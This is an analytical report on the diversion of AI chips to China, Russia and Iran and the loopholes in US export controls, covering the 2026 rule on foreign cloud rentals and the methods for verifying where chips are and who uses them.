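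The tracker can't single out AI chips, though its data may include a large consignment of them. The tier in which Indian exports surged in the summer of 2024 includes customs code 847150, which the Mumbai exporter used for its Dell servers. Exports of those servers averaged about $60 million a month from April to August, so they may explain much of the surge. If so, the drop in September could be partly due to the end of one deal, as well as the American warning to Indian banks.

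### AI chips reaching China

In its 9 September study, C4ADS (2026) used more specific records but covered only China. It searched Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026, Southeast Asian shipment data from 2023 to 2025, and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

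The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the two findings together come to only about 500 chips, or somewhat more if the shipments included many cheaper models. The trade is also more concentrated than "50 shipments" suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong importer, Profit New, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. Some valuable consignments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round prices. A detour through Vietnam can be innocent, because the country has chip-testing plants.

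The third part of the study is about who owns Megaspeed. Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, acquired it in 2023, but C4ADS couldn't establish who owns Swiftdata. C4ADS values Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and says only that the company's owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware goes beyond the evidence when it describes all of that hardware as having gone to China.

Procurement records need similar care. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives examples ranging from a signed contract for four A100s to a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) points out that even an award doesn't show that the winner delivered anything. Costello (2026), of the data firm WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in such procurement.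 About 500 of these records concern military units seeking Nvidia products, though Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* notes that some of these attempts may have failed.

Stronger evidence appeared in November 2026, when AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported a purchase made a month earlier. According to The Insider, a Russian outlet, the university paid about $123,000 for two chips, and Reuters, which found the records, could not establish where the chips had come from.

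| Record | What an investigator can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| National trade statistics | Sudden changes on a route, by month | Chip model, maker and final user |
| Individual shipment records | Seller, buyer, price, sometimes the model | Goods under a false description; resale after arrival |
| Procurement notices | Which institution wanted or ordered a chip | Whether it arrived, and by what route |
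| Company registers | Directors, addresses, founding dates | Who stands behind a nominee |
| Court papers | Private messages, payments, forged forms | Schemes nobody caught; the truth of untested charges |
| Site inspections | Whether installed chips match purchases | Sites the owner didn't declare |

### Why ordinary chips leak more easily

On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* that specialists had identified a Jetson Orin module in an S-71 cruise missile. The agency published a photograph and said the part "may indicate" the use of AI. Ukraine is a party to the war and wants tighter sanctions, but Nvidia didn't dispute the identification in its reply, printed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. The company said it doesn't offer the modules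 in Russia, that resellers have many used ones, and that it can't track products after selling them.

The module appears to be a Jetson Orin NX, which could process camera images and help guide the missile to its target. It does up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second on sparse data, or about 78 trillion on dense data. The dense figure gives it a TPP of about 630, which is far below the main US threshold and a twenty-fifth of an H100's. Tom's Hardware calls the Jetson uncontrolled, which is fair for most destinations, but selling one to Russia still breaks the sanctions. Tom's Hardware dates the chip's packaging to March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October 2025. Either way, the part left the factory about three years or more after the embargo began.

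A German shop sells these modules for €685, so the price of one H100 server would buy more than 300 of them. Students and robotics firms buy them one or two at a time, and no distributor can investigate every such customer. Other parts in Russian weapons are even cheaper. Feldstein and Brauer report that the generator in the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and cooling systems, and that the drone's flight controller has components also found in washing machines. Russian engineers use civilian chips with added heat sinks and insulation instead of military-grade versions that tolerate high temperatures.

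Gerut reports that manufacturers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, only a small percentage of which are AI processors. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American. Ukrainians injured in Russian air strikes are suing Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel in Texas, but the companies argue that they didn't make the sales. AI servers, by contrast, come from a few manufacturers, carry serial numbers and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so a seller can justify spending a day investigating an order.

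The higher price also makes deceiving that seller more profitable. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Ordinary chips are diverted through thousands of small sales that nobody has time to check, while AI servers are diverted through fewer, much larger deals in which somebody has usually lied about the customer.

### The UAE as a trading hub

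Dubai's traders resell goods from around the world, and many did business with Russia and Iran long before there was demand for AI servers. Feldstein and Brauer report that the UAE sent Russia 15 times as many chips in 2022 as in 2021, and that a "cottage industry" of electronics brokers had settled in Dubai. The increase was so large partly because the trade had been small. The KSE Institute had earlier estimated that about 5% of Russia's imports of high-priority goods came from the UAE in 2023. A US Senate report put Russia's imports of goods for military production at $8.8 billion from January to October that year. If the two figures cover the same goods, the UAE's share was about $440 million.

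In April 2023, the US Treasury sanctioned the Emirati companies Hulm Al Sahra, an electronics trader, and Aeromotus, a drone supplier, over their dealings with Russia. Cases involving Iran go back to at least 2006, when BIS restricted exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai firm, after investigators linked its network to electronic parts in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008, US prosecutors charged the firm and others with sending such parts to Iran through Dubai.

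Later Iranian buyers have used similar methods. Kambiz Attar Kashani, an American-Iranian citizen, used two companies in the UAE to obtain American electronics, software and data-storage systems for customers in Iran, including the central bank. A federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2023. In 2025 prosecutors in the same district charged two Iranians with buying parts for military drones, partly by posing as an Emirati company. None of these cases involved data-centre AI chips, but institutions like Kashani's customers might want them.

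The US government nevertheless describes the UAE as a regional leader in trade control. This is defensible as a comparison with its neighbours, given the UAE's export-control law and licensing office. The UAE passed the first version of that law months after BIS had proposed a special category for "destinations of diversion concern". But a country with a good licensing office can still have a large diversion trade, and outsiders can't tell whether enforcement has reduced diversion without detailed Emirati trade figures.

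### Prosecutions, penalties and staff

In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggled semiconductor technology, all of it related to China. Two settlements make up more than four-fifths of the total. Applied Materials accepted a $252 million penalty for sending chipmaking equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology that went to a Chinese university. Neither case involved smuggled AI accelerators, so the total is a poor measure of how much chip smugglers risk losing.

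The main risk for people who divert chips is prison. The owner of Hao Global, who faced up to ten years, admitted his part in a scheme involving 1,776 H100s. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw in March 2026 with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme. He pleaded not guilty, and the company isn't a defendant. Another defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro had a financial reason not to ask too many questions. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided 5% of what Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025.

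Compliance checks sometimes work. Prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 with forged papers naming buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and an attempt to order 500 more servers also failed. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, Zheng allegedly told him to delete the references because they would attract the government's attention.

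BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in the mid-2020s, with one responsible for most of Southeast Asia. Congress has since given the agency another $44 million and provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which Gerut says would double the export control workforce. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, expects BIS to send more agents to Turkey and the UAE, but told Gerut that China-related cases come first. A new officer in Dubai might therefore spend little time on servers bound for Russia.

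### How much the known cases represent

Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases of diversion to China in 2024 and 2025 and reached a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, the total would fall by about 40%.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate unreported smuggling. The first started from the known cases, reduced them to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and compared the result with estimates from the think tank CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk.

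| Estimate (China only) | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

These aren't three independent measurements. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS.

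Taken at face value, the known cases equal 43% of Epoch AI's median estimate, or 18% to 97% across its range. But Epoch AI doubts that all the alleged chips reached China, and assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of the real trade. Its range for this rate is 10–80% in the text but 10–60% in a note. The rate is an informed guess, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Slow investigations add to the uncertainty, because charges over shipments in 2025 may not appear until 2028.

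No comparable estimate exists for Russia or Iran. Applying the 25% Chinese rate to the 8,900 chips in the Mumbai case would imply about 36,000 chips for Russia, more than the ceiling estimated earlier for its entire stock. The rate probably doesn't apply to Russia, because the Mumbai servers were accurately labelled and so were far easier for journalists to find than falsely labelled goods.

### Are AI racks too heavy to smuggle?

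Nvidia has long played down the problem. DigiTimes reported in 2025 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no concrete evidence of AI chip resales, and he has joked that nobody can put a nearly two-ton rack in a backpack. The company also argues that large systems need support, which it refuses to provide for diverted ones, and it told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure".

Smugglers rarely need to move a full rack, so weight hasn't stopped them. Hao Global's boards, each with up to eight H100s, travelled by ordinary courier from North Carolina to New York and then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong. Even complete eight-chip servers are normal air freight.

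Serial numbers make a server traceable only if someone checks them against the machines on site. *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, an article in The Economist, quotes an executive at a server maker who said that verifying every end user properly was "practically impossible". The magazine also found that servers often change hands after passing their first inspection. Technical ways of confirming a chip's location could help, but they would have to work even when a machine's owner wants to hide it.

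Repairs in China weaken the servicing argument because they show that customers can keep the hardware running without Nvidia. *Repairs of Banned Nvidia GPUs Surge in China* describes a Chinese firm that repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a room that can hold 256 servers. Some of those chips may have entered China lawfully before the controls, so the repairs don't prove smuggling. Notebookcheck reports that Chinese dealers have plenty of chips for buyers who will do without official support. Leading Chinese technology companies mostly avoid illicit hardware because it would endanger their business abroad, but a firm already on a US blacklist has less to lose.

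Nvidia can fairly call diversion rare as a share of its sales. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But that is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and more than 50 times the middle estimate for Russia. The weight argument may also become stronger as customers move to liquid-cooled 72-chip racks, which need special plumbing and are hard to install without being noticed, but for now manufacturers also sell the B300 in eight-chip servers.

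## Measuring computing power rented from abroad

A Russian bank that can't buy or smuggle a server can try to rent one in Almaty or Kuala Lumpur. It opens an account with a cloud provider, reserves chips, and uploads its program and training data. The chips stay abroad, and the bank downloads the finished model as a file. Even a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection can download in about four and a half hours.

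### Why rental escaped the controls

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents computing time receives only the results of calculations. BIS concluded in January 2009 that such rentals fell outside its rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

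The October 2023 controls required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a D:5 headquarters or parent, but left unclear whether this included chips that such a company only used over a network. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia built businesses on this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips while local operators rented computing time to Chinese customers.

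In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip sales to China. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clear power over cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. The rule BIS issued in November therefore regulates the chips in the data centre and applies to the rental service only through those chips.

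### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export controlled AI chips or servers, or to pass them on abroad, if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP values.

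The rule applies to data centres in every foreign country, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for those run by American companies. G42 can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that its approved status doesn't override the new control, so G42 would need a licence to rent computing power above the limit to a Chinese or Russian company. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

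By National Law Review's count, 758 H100s exceed the limit, or 95 servers with eight chips each. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, they would perform:

758 chips × 989 × 10^12 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a ninth of the computation used to train GPT-4. But developers have since learned to do more with less computation. In its technical report on the V3 model, released in December 2024, DeepSeek said the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, excluding earlier experiments. H800s do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, so a customer with 758 H100s could supply the same amount of computation in about five months.

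The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300, using National Law Review's TPP figures and 16-bit speeds from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | 16-bit FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The B300's TPP reflects its 4-bit speed, so the limit is stricter for customers who train models on it at 16 bits than for those who run finished models.

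TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A Russian company could rent 750 H100s for just over two years and perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required without passing the limit. A company that rented 10,000 H100s for a single day would far exceed the limit but perform only about a seventh as many operations as 758 chips would in 90 days. To compare rentals, an analyst needs chip-hours from contracts or invoices as well as the number of chips. One H100-hour at 40% utilisation is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

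### Linked sites, customer checks and existing contracts

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and letting a customer pool them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

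Before selling servers to a foreign data centre, a supplier should also obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

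The rule also covers indirect use, where a data centre's permitted customer trains models for a D:5 company, helps to train them or provides models to the company (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)). A Kazakh start-up that rented 758 H100s and supplied its model to a Russian retailer could therefore create a licensing problem for its cloud provider, even if the retailer never had an account with that provider.

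After delivery, changing from a permitted use to a restricted one still requires a licence, because BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country even if the server does not move. According to National Law Review, suppliers must tell recipients about this requirement when they ship chips without a licence.

Data centres that already served D:5 customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application isn't enough. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", but Legal 500 notes that BIS hasn't explained what happens to applicants still waiting for a decision at the deadline.

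BIS exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, provided that someone reports the arrangement to it. A Russian online shop could qualify, as could a Chinese video platform, but systems that generate new content do not qualify. A customer could break the exclusive-use condition by also training a language model on the same chips, and BIS would depend on the provider to notice.

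### Does the limit apply to each company or to all of them together?

The rule doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. In the preamble, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "companies" in one passage and to "an entity" in another. The definition of aggregate TPP covers how to add the TPP of multiple chips, but not whether to combine the totals of different customers. WilmerHale's summary describes the total access that covered companies receive, which suggests a combined limit, while National Law Review refers to access for "a company". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unresolved.

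Suppose a data centre rents 750 H100s to a Chinese company, and the Russian bank VTB asks to rent one server with eight more. If BIS counts each company separately, both customers are below the limit. If it counts them together, the total is 758 and the data centre needs a licence.

The difference becomes much larger with many customers. If the limit applied to each customer separately, forty unrelated Russian companies could each rent 750 H100s from the same data centre, for a total of 30,000 chips. That is about as many as the highest estimate of Russia's own stock. Under a combined limit, they could rent only 757 between them.

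Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add up the use of all its D:5 customers. Other operators may not, so an analyst should record each customer's use separately to be able to calculate either total later.

### The older control on chips "for" a company

BIS's reading of section 744.23 adds a separate test of whether a D:5 company bought the chips or uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size. If a Russian company uses 120 of the 200 H100s in a Bishkek data centre, its share comes to only 1.9 million TPP, but BIS would still require a licence.

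A single customer reaches the half-share limit first in data centres with less than 24 million TPP, or about 1,500 H100s, and the 12-million limit first in larger ones. Two unrelated Russian companies that each used 45% of the Bishkek site would pass both tests, because neither would use more than half and their combined use would be far below 12 million TPP.

BIS also applies this reading to past deals, so a provider with an older Russian contract can't rely on the 90-day period alone. BIS may regard the original shipment of the provider's chips as a violation.

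### What Russian and Iranian customers can rent

There appears to be no public count of the AI chips that Russian or Iranian customers rent abroad, and the earlier estimates of the two countries' stocks don't include rentals. One contract just below the limit, for 757 H100s, would add about 6% to the middle estimate for Russia. It would equal a quarter of the highest estimate for Iran and more than seven times the lowest. A contract of that size would therefore add substantially to Iran's computing power, though it would barely help a large Chinese laboratory.

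The US Treasury's blocking sanctions bar American cloud companies from serving Sberbank, whatever the size of the contract. The US embargo on Iran also bars them from providing most services there. A provider in Kazakhstan or Malaysia isn't automatically subject to the same prohibitions, but it may lose its banks or chip suppliers if it serves a blocked company.

Under Section 744.24, BIS reviews applications for large rentals to Russia case by case, whereas it presumes denial for a single server shipped to Moscow. In theory, then, a Russian company has a better chance of getting approval to rent 1,000 chips abroad than to import eight. BIS would be unlikely to approve such a rental for Sberbank, but the outcome is less predictable for an unsanctioned Russian company in, say, medical imaging.

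SecurityLab's *Серверы за границей, разрешение из Вашингтона* (2026) cites two Russian views that first appeared in Kommersant. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, thinks that nobody can fully control the final users of computing power, but that foreign providers may decide Russian revenue isn't worth the risk of losing new chips from Nvidia and AMD. The analyst Alexei Boyko expects that rental will become harder and more expensive, but that some ways around the restrictions will remain. Neither gives figures, and Tsaplin's company might gain customers if renting abroad became difficult.

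The table applies the headquarters-and-parent test to customers that rent more than the limit.

| Customer | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Sberbank | Yes, because its headquarters are in Russia |
| Yandex's subsidiary in Kazakhstan | Yes, because its ultimate parent is in Russia |
| Nebius, founded by Yandex's Arkady Volozh | No, because its headquarters are in the Netherlands |
| A Dubai company owned by a person living in Moscow | Unclear, though suppliers must ask about this kind of ownership |
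| A Dubai company owned by a Russian living in Dubai | Probably not, unless someone in Russia controls it |
| Moscow State University | Unclear, because BIS refers to both "companies" and "an entity" |
| A private person in Tehran | Probably not, unless acting for a company |

Holland & Knight thinks the customer-check requirement may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. That would help with cases where a Dubai company has an owner in Moscow. Honest Russian emigrants would also face more questions, and a provider may find it easier to refuse them than to establish that they have no controlling partner in Russia.

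### Kazakhstan as a host

Kazakhstan is the most obvious place to look for Russians renting computing power because it is close to Russia, trades with it freely and can buy Nvidia's chips under US licences. In October 2026, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the large Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding said it was placing an order for up to 300 servers with B300 chips. It also announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub". The order, which Bryanski reported for Reuters, is not evidence that a licence was granted or that any servers were delivered.

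If the servers hold eight chips each, the cluster would have 2,400 B300s. At 16-bit precision, these would equal about 6,000 H100s, or nearly half of the middle estimate for Russia's whole stock. The cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in a little over three months at 40% utilisation. Its combined TPP would be almost 11 times the limit.

A single Russian company could rent at most 27 of the 300 servers without passing the TPP limit. The half-share test wouldn't matter, because the company would reach the TPP limit with 9% of the cluster. If BIS counts customers together, 27 servers would be the maximum for all Russian, Chinese and other D:5 companies combined.

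Bryanski also reported that on 26 November Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Vladimir Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Tokayev said Yandex was the country's biggest employer. Putin had signed his decree on the use of foreign data centres after Ukrainian drones hit Russian ones, which gives both companies a practical reason to look abroad. But neither has said whether it will move services to another country, and a welcome for their taxi or software businesses doesn't show that they will get B300s.

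Freedom also has strong reasons to turn large Russian customers away. Its founder, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but renounced his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business links there. Freedom's shares trade on the American Nasdaq exchange, and the group would need Nvidia's cooperation for later orders. BIS can attach conditions to the licence for the first delivery, such as a list of permitted customers or regular reports on use.

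Washington has influence over the Kazakh government too. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes Kazakhstan as the only country in both a US-led AI initiative and a rival Chinese-led one, and reports that Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose between them. Kazakhstan could respond by restricting Russian use of its American chips, or by buying some Chinese chips for customers that US rules exclude.

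### What the rule leaves open

A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. Two such contracts would give it 1,400 chips, well over the limit, without obviously taking either provider past it. The company couldn't easily combine the chips for one training run, because the sites lack fast connections between them. It could still run copies of a finished model at each site or test different versions of a new one. Neither provider would necessarily know about the other's contract, and BIS has announced no central register that would show the total.

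Private accounts create a similar problem. If 100 employees of a Russian company each rented one eight-chip server for their employer, the company would be over the limit with 800 H100s, but a provider would see 100 people with fairly ordinary orders. Because the rule refers to "companies", it is also unclear how far it covers universities, ministries and research institutes that rent for themselves. An army research institute still can't assume that it may rent freely, because of the other end-use rules in part 744.

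The rule mostly can't be enforced in practice on a data centre with only Chinese chips. A Russian company can rent Huawei accelerators in China if a provider has any available, and Beijing has no reason to enforce an American licence requirement. Putting Nvidia chips into a foreign-made server, however, doesn't remove them from US control. The *de minimis* exemption normally allows foreign products with only a small share of American content to escape US rules, but BIS has ruled it out where the seller knows of a restricted use.

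Section 744.24's gap for data centres in the United States matters less for Russia and Iran than for China, because American companies already have to obey the Treasury's sanctions and the Iran embargo. A Chinese company that isn't under sanctions could still rent chips in Texas without breaching the section.

### Industry's objections

Industry lawyers object most strongly to the uncertainty. Providers have until February to obtain licences, but the rule doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers the deadline. Providers' existing contracts may also give them no right to ask about a customer's customers. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12-million limit, which would supply the missing definition. BIS could confirm this, and decide how to count several customers, after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027, but providers would then have less than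 a month before the licence deadline.

WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed companies to export more than twice as much without a licence. That comparison makes the new rule look stricter than it is, because the old allowance covered what one customer could buy in a year, while the new limit covers the chips a customer can use at any one time, with no limit on how long. DeepSeek's published training figures suggest that a higher limit would let a skilled team train a strong model quite quickly.

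The legal objection is stronger against existing rentals than against new shipments. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its control over chips bought for D:5 companies, and it clearly has authority to license the export of a server. Its case is weaker when the server reached Malaysia lawfully two years ago and only the customer has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that it doubted its own authority. A court could uphold the control on new shipments but reject BIS's treatment of a new customer as a transfer.

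DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, told its lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed that rented 18 megawatts of capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. At roughly 2 kilowatts per H100, that is enough power for 9,000 chips, about 12 times the limit. The immediate cause was that the US had added Megaspeed and its units to its Entity List, so the case is only partial evidence that the rental rule works. SecurityLab reports that Megaspeed denies any violations.

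Tsaplin is right that providers can't identify every final user, but large rentals are easy to notice. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month, and a provider has a strong reason to find out who is paying that much. It is much less likely to investigate ten small companies that each pay $110,000 a month, even if all ten have the same backer in Moscow.

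## Verifying where exported chips are and who uses them

Once a server has arrived, BIS depends mostly on what the owner reports. The agency needs to know where the chips are and whose programs they run, but a method that can establish one often can't establish the other. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

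### Paper records and serial numbers

The simplest check is to pick some chips at random and trace their serial numbers through invoices, air waybills and warehouse logs. This is cheap, requires no access to the data centre and works even for chips sold years ago, if the companies kept their records. But a complete trail proves only that the documents are consistent with each other.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low because sellers can forge documents and the trail soon becomes hard to follow. Many of Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors and then numerous small resellers around the world. The paper recommends the check mainly for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries don't sell directly to forbidden customers.

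Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s that November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Both can be true if Megaspeed bought the chips from someone else, in which case Nvidia's sales records would not show who had them.

BIS could close some of this gap with a central register of chip serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS's existing licence and export records show how many chips a company has received, but not how many are on its premises today.

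### Site visits, video and returned chips

An inspector can detect missing chips at a data centre by checking a random sample. Suppose a site in Abu Dhabi should hold 35,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. If the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 95%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 chips for the same chance.

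This assumes that the chips on show are real. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the dummy servers had copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify who is showing them around and to check that the machines work. They also suggest attestation, in which a chip signs a message with a built-in secret key that a dummy would lack.

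Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective, and visits work for chips of any age. They are also the most intrusive check and need more staff than BIS has. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Inspectors also can't tell from one visit what will happen to the chips the following week, so a visit's value depends on the owner not knowing when the next one will come.

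Video inspections let auditors check chips without travelling, but the owner could fake the feed with AI. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code during the call. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as moderately effective.

Their most unusual proposal is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. An owner who had secretly sold half of its chips would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five such requests. The disruption would be small, since a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that the operator already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. It would be greater for GB300s, which come on modules with two AI chips each.

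Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but the requests would work less well near Russia. A courier can fly from Moscow to Almaty in about five hours, with no ordinary customs check on arrival, so an owner who had lent chips to a Russian customer could often get them back before the deadline. Return requests are better at catching chips that the owner has sold.

### Power meters and satellites

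Large data centres are hard to hide because they need grid connections and cooling equipment, and they give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Analysts can also roughly estimate how many chips a site has from its electricity use. These methods require no new hardware on the chips, and satellites can observe a site without the owner's permission. Ansari considers power monitoring ready to use now for finding large sites, but not yet for telling AI work from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

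Power consumption is a poor way to detect missing chips. If the owner of 35,000 GB300s sold 5% of them, consumption would fall from about 82 megawatts to 78, but a week of lighter use could equally explain the drop. Small sites also use too little power to stand out. Ansari mentions that training BLOOM, a large language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. If ten Russian buyers split the servers from the Mumbai case, each would need only about 1.2 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

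### Timing a signal

A chip with a built-in key can also help to prove where it is. A "landmark" server at a known address sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a signal that comes back after 10 milliseconds has travelled for at most 5 in each direction:

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

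The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply proves little, since either distance or a busy network could cause it.

A determined smuggler might use radio links, because radio waves travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply rules out a place completely only if it arrives sooner than a radio signal could travel there and back. The table gives approximate straight-line distances.

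| Landmark server | Place to rule out | Distance | Round trip by fibre | Round trip by radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | Nearest Iranian mainland | 230 km | 2.3 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | Bandar Abbas | 360 km | 3.6 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | Tehran | 1,280 km | 12.8 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Almaty | Nearest Chinese territory | 270 km | 2.7 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Almaty | Nearest Russian territory | 880 km | 8.8 ms | 5.9 ms |
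| Almaty | Novosibirsk | 1,380 km | 13.8 ms | 9.2 ms |

A 10-millisecond limit on response time isn't strict enough for servers in Abu Dhabi or Almaty. A chip that answered the Abu Dhabi server within that limit could be anywhere in southern Iran, and one that answered the Almaty server could be in a strip of southern Siberia. A 5-millisecond limit in Almaty would rule out all of Russia but not China. In Abu Dhabi, the limit would have to be below 1.5 milliseconds to rule out mainland Iran, and lower still to rule out Iran's islands in the Gulf.

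Response-time limits this strict are possible only if a landmark server is close to the data centre. The chip must also answer quickly, because each millisecond it spends computing a signature adds 100 kilometres to how far away it could be by fibre. Pavlodar in Kazakhstan is about 100 kilometres from Russia, so a data centre there would need a limit below 0.7 milliseconds. A single worldwide limit would therefore be too loose for some sites or too strict for others.

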